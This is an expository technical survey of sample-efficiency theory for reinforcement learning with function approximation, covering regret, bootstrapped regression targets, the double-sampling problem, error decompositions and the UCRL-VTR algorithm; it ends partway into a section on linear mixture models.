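# Sample-efficiency guarantees for reinforcement learning with function approximation: value-targeted regression and its assumptions

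## Episodes, value functions and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act well by trial and error. The program observes the state of an environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. It is not told how the environment works. It tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the theory of sample efficiency concerns how much experience it needs before it does nearly as well as possible.

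If the environment has only a few states, the learner can visit each of them many times and record what it finds in a table. Video games, Go and robotics have far too many states for that, so the learner has to generalise from the states it has seen to those it has not. This is called function approximation, and it is usually done by least-squares regression. The learner isn't given the true long-run value of a state, so it computes the regression labels from its own current estimates. Value-targeted regression is least-squares regression in which the label is a value estimate at the observed next state.

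### The decision process

The standard setting is the episodic Markov decision process, described here in the notation of *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Each episode lasts $H$ steps, where $H$ is the horizon. At step $h$ the learner sees a state $s_h$, chooses an action $a_h$ from $A$ possible actions, and receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1. The next state $s_{h+1}$ is drawn from a distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)$, which the learner does not know. "Markov" means that this distribution depends on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there.

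A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for each state and step. Its value function $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of rewards from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting from $s$ and following $\pi$. The action-value function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the learner first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. Some policy is optimal from every state at once, and its value functions $V^\star$ and $Q^\star$ satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

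$$Q_h^\star(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}^\star(s')\big],\qquad V_h^\star(s)=\max_a Q_h^\star(s,a),\qquad V_{H+1}^\star=0.$$

Given $P$, one can solve this by working backwards from the last step. The policy that takes the action with the highest $Q_h^\star(s,a)$ is optimal, so $Q^\star$ is all one needs to act.

The right-hand side of the equation makes sense for functions other than $Q^\star$ too. For any function $f$ of a state and an action, write $V_f(s)=\max_a f(s,a)$. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}_h$ turns $f$ into a new function,

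$$(\mathcal{T}_h f)(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_f(s')\big],$$

the expected reward plus the best value of $f$ at the next state. A candidate for $Q^\star$ is a list $f=(f_1,\dots,f_H)$, with $f_{H+1}=0$, and its Bellman error at step $h$ is the difference $f_h-\mathcal{T}_h f_{h+1}$. Only $Q^\star$ has zero Bellman error at every state, action and step.

### Regret, suboptimality and the number of states

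Suppose the learner plays $K$ episodes, which is $T=KH$ steps, and uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. Its regret is the total reward it loses in expectation compared with an optimal policy:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_1^\star(s_1^k)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\big].$$

A learner that never improves has regret proportional to $K$. If regret grows only like $\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$.

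Low regret requires deliberate exploration. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) illustrates this with a "combination lock", a chain of states with a single reward at the far end. At each step, one of two actions leads onward and the other makes the reward unreachable. A learner that acts at random reaches the reward in a given episode with probability about $2^{-H}$, which is about one in a billion for $H=30$.

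Suboptimality, $V_1^\star(s_1)-V_1^\pi(s_1)$, is the counterpart of regret for a single policy $\pi$ that the learner outputs at the end. It is the natural measure when the learner has a fixed dataset and never acts while learning.

A regret bound yields a bound on suboptimality by a short argument in Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* Fix the starting state, run the learner for $K$ episodes, and pick one of its $K$ policies uniformly at random. (The random draw matters, because a bound on the sum guarantees nothing about any particular policy, the last one included.) The expected suboptimality of the pick is exactly $\mathrm{Regret}(K)/K$. None of the terms is negative, so by Markov's inequality the pick is within $3\,\mathrm{Regret}(K)/K$ of optimal with probability at least $2/3$. If the regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}=C\sqrt{KH}$, a suboptimality of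 $\varepsilon$ therefore takes

$$K=\frac{9\,C^2H}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. For the linear algorithm of Jin, Wang and colleagues, whose regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ with $d$ the number of features, this comes to order $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithms. The paper's own remark has $H^3$ in place of $H^4$, one factor of $H$ fewer than its regret bound delivers.

A regret bound is a stronger result than a sample-complexity guarantee, because converting the guarantee into a regret bound gives a worse rate. A learner that finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples and then plays it for the remaining time has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, not $\sqrt{T}$.

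In the tabular case, the learner assumes nothing about how the $S$ states resemble one another. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues prove that every algorithm then has regret of order at least $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ on some decision process, where $T = HK$ is the number of steps in $K$ episodes. Foster and Rakhlin give the optimal tabular rate as $\sqrt{HSAT}$, but their $T$ counts episodes and their rewards sum to at most 1 over an episode. Rescaling their rewards by $H$ and writing $K$ for their $T$ turns this rate into $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, which equals the lower bound above. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) has a bound of $\sqrt{H^5SAT}$, again with $T$ in episodes. This matches the rate of the simpler of the two 2018 Q-learning algorithms.

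All of these bounds grow with $\sqrt{S}$, so they are useless in large problems. A learner needs on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to bring the average regret per episode down to $\varepsilon$. If a state consists of 50 yes-or-no variables, which is small compared with a camera image, then $S=2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$. With two actions, ten steps and $\varepsilon=1$, a tenth of the highest possible return, the formula gives about $2\times10^{18}$ episodes. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because the bound is a lower bound. Assumptions about the structure of the problem can help, and they are meant to replace $S$ with some measure of the size of a function class.

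### Regression over a class of functions

Ordinary regression faces the same obstacle, and statisticians have a well-understood way round it. Let $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ be independent draws from one distribution, and let $f^\star(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ be the true conditional mean. With no restriction on $f^\star$, the number of examples has to grow with the number of possible inputs. So one fixes a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate functions in advance and picks the member $\hat f$ with the least squared error on the data. If $\mathcal{F}$ is finite and contains $f^\star$, and all labels and predictions lie in a common interval $[0,B]$, then, as Foster and Rakhlin state,

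$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-f^\star(x))^2\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}|}{n},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides constants and the dependence on $B$. The number of inputs has disappeared.

The reason is as follows, and most later arguments are variations on it. Let $f$ be a wrong function whose mean squared distance from $f^\star$ is $\Delta$. On each example, the squared error of $f$ minus that of $f^\star$ has mean exactly $\Delta$, since the cross term averages to zero when $f^\star$ is the conditional mean. The variance of this difference is at most $4B^2\Delta$, so the comparison is less noisy when $f$ is close to $f^\star$. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the deviation of an average in terms of its variance, then shows that $f$ fits the data better than $f^\star$ with probability at most $e^{-cn\Delta/B^2}$ for some constant $c$. By a union bound over $\mathcal{F}$, the probability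 that this happens for any function with $\Delta$ larger than about $B^2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n$ is below $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the function that fits the data best is closer to $f^\star$ than that. For losses without this link between mean and variance, the rate is only $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|/n}$.

The logarithm makes large classes affordable. A million candidates contribute a factor of about 14, and a million million contribute 28.

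Linear functions and neural networks form infinite classes, for which $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is meaningless. The remedy is to count functions only up to a resolution $\alpha$. The covering number $N(\mathcal{F},\alpha)$ is the number of functions needed so that every member of $\mathcal{F}$ is within $\alpha$ of one of them at every input. Two functions that close have squared errors within $2B\alpha$ of each other, so one can run the union bound over the cover alone, set $\alpha=1/n$, and lose only a term of order $1/n$. For functions $\langle\phi(x),w\rangle$ with $d$ features, $\|\phi(x)\|\le 1$ and $\|w\|\le W$, a cover of the ball of weight vectors gives

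$$\log N(\mathcal{F},\alpha)\le d\,\log\!\big(1+2W/\alpha\big),$$

and the error is of order $d/n$ up to a logarithm. The number of parameters thus takes the place of $\log|\mathcal{F}|$. Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, remove the logarithm with a finer measure of size, which looks only at functions near the best one and asks how well they can fit random signs.

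Realizability is the assumption that the chosen class contains the true object. That object is $f^\star$ in regression. In reinforcement learning it is $Q^\star$, or the true transition model when the class consists of models.

### Bootstrapped targets

To use regression for $Q^\star$ the learner needs labels whose conditional mean is $Q_h^\star(s,a)$, and it has none. The rewards it went on to collect after $(s,a)$ will not do, because they measure the policy it was following at the time, which may have been a poor one. The usual substitute is a bootstrapped target. Given a current estimate $g$ of the values at the next step, the learner labels the transition $(s,a,r,s')$ with

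$$y=r+V_g(s').$$

The conditional mean of this label is $(\mathcal{T}_h g)(s,a)$, by the definition of the Bellman operator. So this is an ordinary regression, but it recovers $\mathcal{T}_h g$ rather than $Q_h^\star$. The two are equal if $g = Q_{h+1}^\star$.

The class at step $h$ must then contain $\mathcal{T}_h g$ for whatever $g$ the learner has arrived at. Bellman completeness is the assumption that applying $\mathcal{T}$ to any function in the class gives a function in the same class, or in a second class given for the purpose. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding functions to a class never harms realizability but can break completeness.

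### Why the target stays frozen

Since the goal is an $f$ with small Bellman error, it seems more direct to search for all of $f_1,\dots,f_H$ at once by minimising the squared temporal-difference error $(f_h(s,a)-r-V_{f_{h+1}}(s'))^2$ over the data. The candidate $f$ then appears in both the prediction $f_h(s,a)$ and the target $r+V_{f_{h+1}}(s')$.

A two-step episode with a single action shows what goes wrong. From the start state, the learner gets no reward and moves to state "heads" or state "tails" with probability one half each. Heads then gives reward 1 and tails gives 0. The true values are 1 for heads, 0 for tails and $\tfrac12$ for the start, and they have no Bellman error anywhere. But their squared temporal-difference error at the first step is always $\tfrac14$, because the prediction is $\tfrac12$ and the target is either 1 or 0. The values $\tfrac34$ for heads, $\tfrac14$ for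 tails and $\tfrac12$ for the start have a squared error of $\tfrac1{16}$ at each step. Their total is $\tfrac18$, which is less than the true values' total of $\tfrac14$. These wrong values are the exact minimiser of the squared error, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the function class.

In general, for any prediction $f$ and any $g$ used in the target,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,a)-r-V_g(s'))^2\,\big|\,s,a\big]=\big(f(s,a)-(\mathcal{T}_h g)(s,a)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big(V_g(s')\big).$$

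This is the rule that the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. With $g=f_{h+1}$, the first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, which is the quantity to minimise. The second is the variance of the candidate's values across possible next states. Chen and Jiang write that this term "incorrectly penalizes functions that have a large variance". Giving the next states more similar values reduces it, as the values $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac14$ do. More data does not remove the variance term, which disappears only if transitions are deterministic. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves the same identity for the "soft" Bellman operator, which replaces the maximum with a smooth function, so the difficulty does not come from the maximum.

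This is the double-sampling problem, named after one cure for it. If the learner could draw a second, independent next state $\tilde s'$ from the same state and action, then $\tfrac12(V_{f_{h+1}}(s')-V_{f_{h+1}}(\tilde s'))^2$ would be an unbiased estimate of the variance, which the learner could subtract. In the coin example, the two draws differ half the time, so the estimate averages $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$, the true variance. Duan and colleagues show that, with double samples, minimising the corrected error works with almost no assumptions on the class or the process. But a second draw requires a simulator or an environment that the learner can rewind.

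Suppose the learner sees only one next state per transition. Then for every algorithm there is a decision process with $S$ states and one action, and a class of only two functions, on which the algorithm's expected Bellman error exceeds the better function's by at least order $\min\{1,\sqrt{S}/n\}$. Ordinary regression over two functions would have an error of order $\log 2/n$. The lower bound depends on the number of states, and only a further assumption, such as completeness, removes this dependence.

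The way out in practice is to freeze the target. If the learner fixes $g$ before it starts fitting $f$, the variance term in the identity is still there, but it is the same for every candidate $f$ and has no influence on which one wins. Fitted Q-iteration works like this. In an episodic process it sets $\hat f_{H+1}=0$ and then, for $h=H,H-1,\dots,1$, computes

$$\hat f_h=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_h}\frac1n\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\big(f(s,a)-r-V_{\hat f_{h+1}}(s')\big)^2 .$$

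On the coin flip, it first learns the values 1 and 0 for the two outcomes and freezes them. It then fits the start state to labels that are 1 half the time and 0 half the time, which gives the correct value, $\tfrac12$. Deep reinforcement learning uses a looser form of the same method. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) explains that temporal-difference methods, including the Atari-playing DQN, follow a "semi-gradient", meaning they adjust the prediction and treat the target as a constant.

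Freezing $\hat f_{h+1}$ turns one hard problem into $H$ regressions, which are not quite standard because $\hat f_{h+1}$ may depend on the data the learner is about to reuse.

### Two senses of value-targeted regression

Everything so far has been value-targeted regression in the broad sense, where the learner fits a value function to bootstrapped targets. In the narrow sense it fits a transition model. The learner has a class $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate models and, for each past transition $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$, a frozen value estimate $V_i$. It chooses the model that best predicts the value of the next state:

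$$\hat P=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)}[V_i(s')]-V_i(s_i')\Big)^2 .$$

In the coin example, a model is a single number $p$, the probability of heads. If heads has value 1 and tails has value 0, the prediction is $p$, the labels are ones and zeros, and the best fit is the observed share of heads. If heads and tails had equal value, the regression could not determine $p$ because every $p$ would fit equally well, but every $p$ would still predict the expected value correctly.

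Neither version has to estimate the full distribution over next states. The linear algorithm of Jin, Wang and colleagues, which is of the broad kind, predicts expected values accurately even though no finite sample would be enough to estimate that distribution in their setting. If the true model belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, then the true expected value of the next state is among the candidate predictions for every $V_i$, so realizability of the model replaces the completeness assumption that the broad version needs. But a learner with a fitted model has to plan in it before acting, while a fitted $Q$ gives the greedy action immediately.

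## How prediction error turns into lost reward

Regression gives the learner a list $f=(f_1,\dots,f_H)$ that at best approximates $Q^\star$. The learner then follows the greedy policy $\pi_f$, which takes the action with the highest $f_h(s,a)$ at each state. The Bellman error $f_h-\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}$ is a more useful starting point for measuring how much reward this policy loses than the distance between $f$ and $Q^\star$, because in fitted Q-iteration the Bellman error is the error of the regression at step $h$.

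### The decomposition

The estimate $f$ predicts a return of $V_{f_1}(s_1)$ from the starting state. Let $s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H$ be an episode played with $\pi_f$. Since $V_{f_{H+1}}=0$, the prediction is a telescoping sum along the episode,

$$V_{f_1}(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(V_{f_h}(s_h)-V_{f_{h+1}}(s_{h+1})\big).$$

Now subtract the rewards and take expectations:

$$\begin{aligned}
V_{f_1}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi_f}(s_1)
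&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(V_{f_h}(s_h)-r_h(s_h,a_h)-V_{f_{h+1}}(s_{h+1})\big)\Big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(f_h(s_h,a_h)-r_h(s_h,a_h)-V_{f_{h+1}}(s_{h+1})\big)\Big]\\
&=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\big[(f_h-\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1})(s_h,a_h)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses $V_{f_h}(s_h)=f_h(s_h,a_h)$, which holds because $a_h$ is the greedy action. The third averages over $s_{h+1}$ given $s_h$ and $a_h$, which turns the reward plus the next value into $\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}$. The result is exact for any list of functions $f$, however inaccurate.

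The same steps work for an episode played with the optimal policy $\pi^\star$, except that its actions need not be greedy for $f$. All one knows is that $V_{f_h}(s_h)\ge f_h(s_h,a_h)$, and the second line becomes an inequality:

$$V_1^\star(s_1)-V_{f_1}(s_1)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[(\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}-f_h)(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The slack is the sum of the expected gaps $V_{f_h}(s_h)-f_h(s_h,a_h)$ under $\pi^\star$. *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) uses an exact version that keeps a term of this kind because it has to cover policies that are not greedy. The argument does not use the optimality of $\pi^\star$, so any comparison policy can replace it.

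Adding the two results removes the prediction $V_{f_1}(s_1)$ and leaves

$$V_1^\star(s_1)-V_1^{\pi_f}(s_1)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}-f_h\big]+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\big[f_h-\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}\big].$$

The first sum adds up underestimates along the optimal path, which can make the learner avoid good actions. The second adds up overestimates along the learner's own path, which can make it choose bad ones.

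Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove the bound for processes that never end and discount future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of $H$. They trace a cruder version, stated with the largest error over all states, to Williams and Baird (1993). A close relative is the performance difference lemma of Kakade and Langford (2002), which *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies in the form that results from telescoping $V^\star$ instead of $V_f$:

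$$V_1^\star(s_1)-V_1^{\pi_f}(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\big[V_h^\star(s_h)-Q_h^\star(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

This is an equality, but the unknown $Q^\star$ is back.

Working with Bellman errors also saves a factor of the horizon. If these errors are at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the decomposition bounds the loss by $2H\varepsilon$. Bounding the loss through the distance to $Q^\star$ gives a weaker result because errors accumulate backwards. The estimate $f_h$ can be $(H-h+1)\varepsilon$ away from $Q_h^\star$, and a greedy choice can lose twice that at each step, which sums to $H(H+1)\varepsilon$. For $H=30$ the two bounds are $60\varepsilon$ and $930\varepsilon$. In the discounted setting, fitted Q-iteration does not get the better rate. It uses one function for all time steps, and its last iterate $Q_t$ approximates $\mathcal{T}Q_{t-1}$, not $\mathcal{T}Q_t$. Xie and Jiang give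 this as part of the reason its guarantees are quadratic in $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The errors in the decomposition are signed, so an overestimate at one state can cancel an underestimate at another. Squared losses prevent this cancellation. Averaging signed errors also avoids the double-sampling problem, because $f_h(s,a)-r-V_{f_{h+1}}(s')$ is an unbiased estimate of the Bellman error even with a single next state. Xie and Jiang use this in an algorithm, but it needs a second function class to represent the ratio of each policy's state-action distribution to the data distribution.

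### Optimism and pessimism

A learner can get rid of one of the two sums by biasing its estimates on purpose.

Optimism removes the sum under $\pi^\star$. It is enough that $f$ predicts at least the optimal return from the starting state, $V_{f_1}(s_1)\ge V_1^\star(s_1)$. The learner can arrange this by keeping a confidence set, meaning all the value functions that fit the data well enough, and picking the member with the highest predicted return. As long as $Q^\star$ is in the set, the prediction cannot be too low. The loss is then at most $V_{f_1}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi_f}(s_1)$, and over $K$ episodes with estimates $f^k$ and policies $\pi_k$,

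$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[(f_h^k-\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}^k)(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

Every error that remains is at a place the learner is about to visit. If it loses reward there, it also gets data there.

Pessimism removes the sum under $\pi_f$. If $f_h\le\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}$ at every state and action, then by the exact identity $\pi_f$ earns at least what $f$ predicts, and only the errors under the comparison policy remain. This suits a fixed dataset, where the learner cannot control where $\pi_f$ would lead it but the data may include the behaviour of some good policy.

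A one-step problem with two actions shows why optimism suits online learning but pessimism suits learning from a fixed dataset. The learner knows that the first action's reward is 0.5, and it has never tried the second, whose reward is between 0 and 1. Suppose the second action's reward is 0.9. A pessimistic online learner values it at 0, never tries it and loses 0.4 in every episode, whereas an optimistic one values it at 1, tries it once and learns its reward. Now suppose the second action's reward is 0.1 and the learner has only a fixed dataset about the first. An optimistic learner picks the second action and loses 0.4 with no chance to correct the mistake, while a pessimistic one picks the first and loses nothing.

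Most analyses drop one of the sums in this way, but Duan and Wainwright (2024), in *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?*, keep both. The two sums contain the same errors with opposite signs, so they nearly cancel when $\pi_f$ and $\pi^\star$ visit nearly the same states. In many control problems with continuous actions, a small change in policy causes a proportionally small change in the states visited. The gap between the two policies' state distributions is then of the same order as the Bellman error $\varepsilon$, and the loss is of order $H^3\varepsilon^2$ instead of $H\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ samples, the loss shrinks like $1/n$.

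The paper tests this on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It runs fitted Q-iteration with 3,000 linear features on datasets of 36,315 to 442,413 transitions, 80 times at each size. On a log-log plot of loss against dataset size, the 95% interval for the slope over the six largest sizes is $-1.084$ to $-0.905$, which is consistent with $1/n$ but not $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem applies only once $f$ is in a neighbourhood of $Q^\star$, so optimism or pessimism may still be necessary to get there. Its smoothness conditions also exclude some of the hard instances used to prove the usual lower bounds.

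### The price of the wrong distribution

Regression controls the average squared Bellman error under the data distribution $\mu$. The decomposition uses the average error under $\pi^\star$ or $\pi_f$, and $\mu$ generally differs from the distributions these policies induce.

The difference can cause a large loss of reward. Suppose that from the start state, "left" leads to state L, where the reward is 0.6, and "right" leads to state R, where the reward is 0. The first step gives no reward. Suppose also that only one in a thousand of the second-step data points comes from R, and that the estimate is correct at L but has $f_2=1$ at R. Its mean squared error under the data is $0.001\times1^2=0.001$. At the start, $f_1$ is 0.6 for left and 1 for right, which is consistent with $f_2$ and adds no Bellman error. The greedy policy goes right and gets no reward, so it loses all of the 0.6 available.

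The error under $\pi_f$ is 1, the predicted return of 1 minus the true return of 0. The error under $\pi^\star$ is zero because the optimal policy never visits R. The bound on the loss is therefore 1. It exceeds the actual loss by 0.4, which is the difference between the estimated values of right and left at the start state. Even a careful learner can produce such an inaccurate value estimate, because a thousand independent draws from this distribution all miss R with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

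The usual way to pass from one distribution to another is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is at $(s,a)$ at step $h$, let $w=d_h^\pi/\mu_h$, and write $\delta_h$ for the Bellman error. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta_h]\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w\,\delta_h]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[\delta_h^2]}.$$

In the example, $w=1000$ at R and zero elsewhere, so $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]=1000$ and the right-hand side is $\sqrt{1000\times0.001}=1$. The inequality is tight here, so a better proof could not remove the factor. Xie and Jiang's bound includes the factor in this form. $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ is never larger than concentrability, the largest value of the ratio $w$ over all policies, which is the more common assumption about fixed datasets.

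An online learner chooses its own data, but it has the same problem. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) explain in *Bellman Eluder Dimension* that the regret in episode $k$ depends on the error of $f^k$ under the current policy $\pi_k$, while the regression bounds its squared error under the earlier policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{k-1}$. Optimism makes $\pi_k$ differ from its predecessors by design. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* that a direct change of distribution fails in the first episodes, because the new policy can reach states that the old ones hardly ever visited, and the ratio between the new and old state distributions then has no useful bound. Some further assumption has to limit how often this can happen. Every guarantee based on regression relies on the coverage of the data or the structure of the problem to control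 the shift.

### When the learner fits a model

Suppose the learner has estimated a transition model $\hat P$ and, knowing the rewards, computes $f$ by planning in it. Then $f_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V_{f_{h+1}}(s')]$. Subtracting $\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}$, which has the true $P_h$ in the same place, cancels the reward:

$$(f_h-\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1})(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)-P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big)V_{f_{h+1}}(s')=\big\langle \hat P_h-P_h,\;V_{f_{h+1}}\big\rangle(s,a).$$

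So the Bellman error is an inner product between the model's error and the next value function, and the exact identity becomes

$$V_{f_1}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi_f}(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\big[\langle \hat P_h-P_h,\,V_{f_{h+1}}\rangle(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The last step drops out because no value follows it. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, use this form to analyse UCRL-VTR, an algorithm that fits models to value targets. They evaluate the inner products at the states the learner actually visited, which adds noise of mean zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the noise contributes no more than $H\sqrt{2K(H-1)\log(1/\delta)}$ over $K$ episodes. (Their lemma as printed has $V_h$ in the inner product, but its proof derives $V_{h+1}$.)

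The model's error can be large while the inner product is zero. Let action $a$ lead to state X with probability 0.9 and to state Y with probability 0.1, and let the model have these the wrong way round. Both states pay 1 at the second step, and action $b$ leads to a state that pays 0.5. The total-variation distance between two distributions, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is at most 1, and here it is 0.8. Yet the value error is

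$$(0.1-0.9)\times1+(0.9-0.1)\times1=0.$$

The model correctly predicts a return of 1 for action $a$, and the plan is optimal. If Y gives a reward of 0 instead, the same model predicts 0.1 for action $a$, whose true value is 0.9. This value error of $-0.8$ makes the learner take $b$ and lose 0.4. A model that is accurate enough for planning under one reward function can therefore lead to a suboptimal action under another.

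Accuracy in total variation is sufficient, because the inner product is at most that distance times the range of $V_{f_{h+1}}$. But it is a stronger condition than the decomposition needs, and it requires more data. With $n$ samples from one state and action and $S$ possible next states, the sum of the absolute errors in the observed frequencies can be as large as about $\sqrt{S/n}$. For a million next states and 10,000 samples, this bound is 10, which is uninformative because the sum never exceeds 2. The average of one fixed value function over the same samples has a standard error of at most half its range divided by $\sqrt n$, or 0.5% of the range, regardless of $S$. The learner's own value function is not fixed, because it depends on the data.

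The inner product also does not change if one subtracts a constant from the value function, since both distributions sum to one. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) uses this in the tabular setting to bound the error after $n$ visits, up to logarithms, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim P}[F(s')]}{n}}+\frac{S\max|F|}{n}$$

for a value-like function $F$. If the possible next states have similar values, the first term is small. The factor $S$ is still there because the proof bounds each transition probability separately, which makes the result valid for every bounded $F$ at once.

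One can also swap the roles of the two processes, taking the expectation over states generated by the model and using the policy's true value function in the inner product. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) uses this version, due to Yu and colleagues (2020), to learn from medical records. A learner with a fixed dataset can sample from the required distribution by simulating the model as often as it likes. But it doesn't know the true value function, so the proof replaces the inner product with its largest absolute value over a class of functions assumed to contain the true one. The resulting bound is small only if the model is accurate for every function in the class, which is generally a stronger requirement than accuracy for the true value function alone.

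In the first version, by contrast, the value function is the learner's own current estimate. Ayoub and colleagues raise the concern that a model fitted to imperfect values might never become good enough. The decomposition largely resolves this concern because the regret bound contains those same imperfect values, not $V^\star$. There is still a distribution shift, and it now involves the value function as well as the states and actions. The model was fitted using past value functions at past states and actions, but it must be accurate for those of the next episode.

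## Fitting a transition model to value targets

Upper-confidence reinforcement learning with value-targeted regression (UCRL-VTR), the algorithm of Ayoub and colleagues, handles this shift by keeping every model that has predicted past values well and planning with the most favourable of them. The learner knows the rewards and has a class $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate models that contains the true one. The transition probabilities $P$ are the same at every step of an episode. A preliminary paper by Jia and colleagues (2020) covered only the linear models described below.

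### One episode of UCRL-VTR

At the start of episode $k$, the learner has a confidence set $B_k$ of models, with $B_1 = \mathcal{P}$. For any model $P'$, let $V^\star_{P'}$ be the optimal value function under $P'$. The episode then runs as follows.

1. The learner plans optimistically. It picks the model $P_k\in B_k$ with the largest $V^\star_{P',1}(s_1^k)$ and works backwards from $V_{H+1,k}=0$:
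$$Q_{h,k}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\big\langle P_k(\cdot\mid s,a),V_{h+1,k}\big\rangle,\qquad V_{h,k}(s)=\max_aQ_{h,k}(s,a).$$
2. It acts greedily, taking the action with the highest $Q_{h,k}(s_h^k,a)$ at each step.
3. After each transition it stores the target $y_{h,k}=V_{h+1,k}(s_{h+1}^k)$, the value that it had assigned to the state it has just reached.
4. At the end of the episode it refits the model by value-targeted regression on all the targets stored so far, with $V_{h+1,i}$ as the frozen value estimate for step $h$ of episode $i$. The result is $\hat P_{k+1}$.
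5. It rebuilds the confidence set around the fit:
$$B_{k+1}=\Big\{P'\in\mathcal{P}:\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big\langle P'-\hat P_{k+1},\,V_{h+1,i}\big\rangle^2(s_h^i,a_h^i)\le\beta_{k+1}\Big\}.$$

The number $\beta_{k+1}$ has to be large enough for the true model to stay in the set with high probability. As long as the true model is in the set, the planned return $V_{1,k}(s_1^k)$ is at least the optimal return.

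The older algorithm UCRL keeps the models whose next-state probabilities match the observed frequencies. In UCRL-VTR, two models are far apart only if they predict different values. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y, and every value function so far has given the two states the same value. The regression then cannot determine the probability of each state, so the set still contains models with every possible split. If a later value function gives X the value 1 and Y the value 0, these models' predictions range from 0 to 1. The optimistic plan uses a model in which the action always leads to X. If that makes the action look best, the learner tries it, and the new target, 1 or 0, gives information about the split.

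### Linear mixture models

A linear mixture model is a transition model that is an unknown weighted sum of $d$ known base models:

$$P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_jP_j(s'\mid s,a).$$

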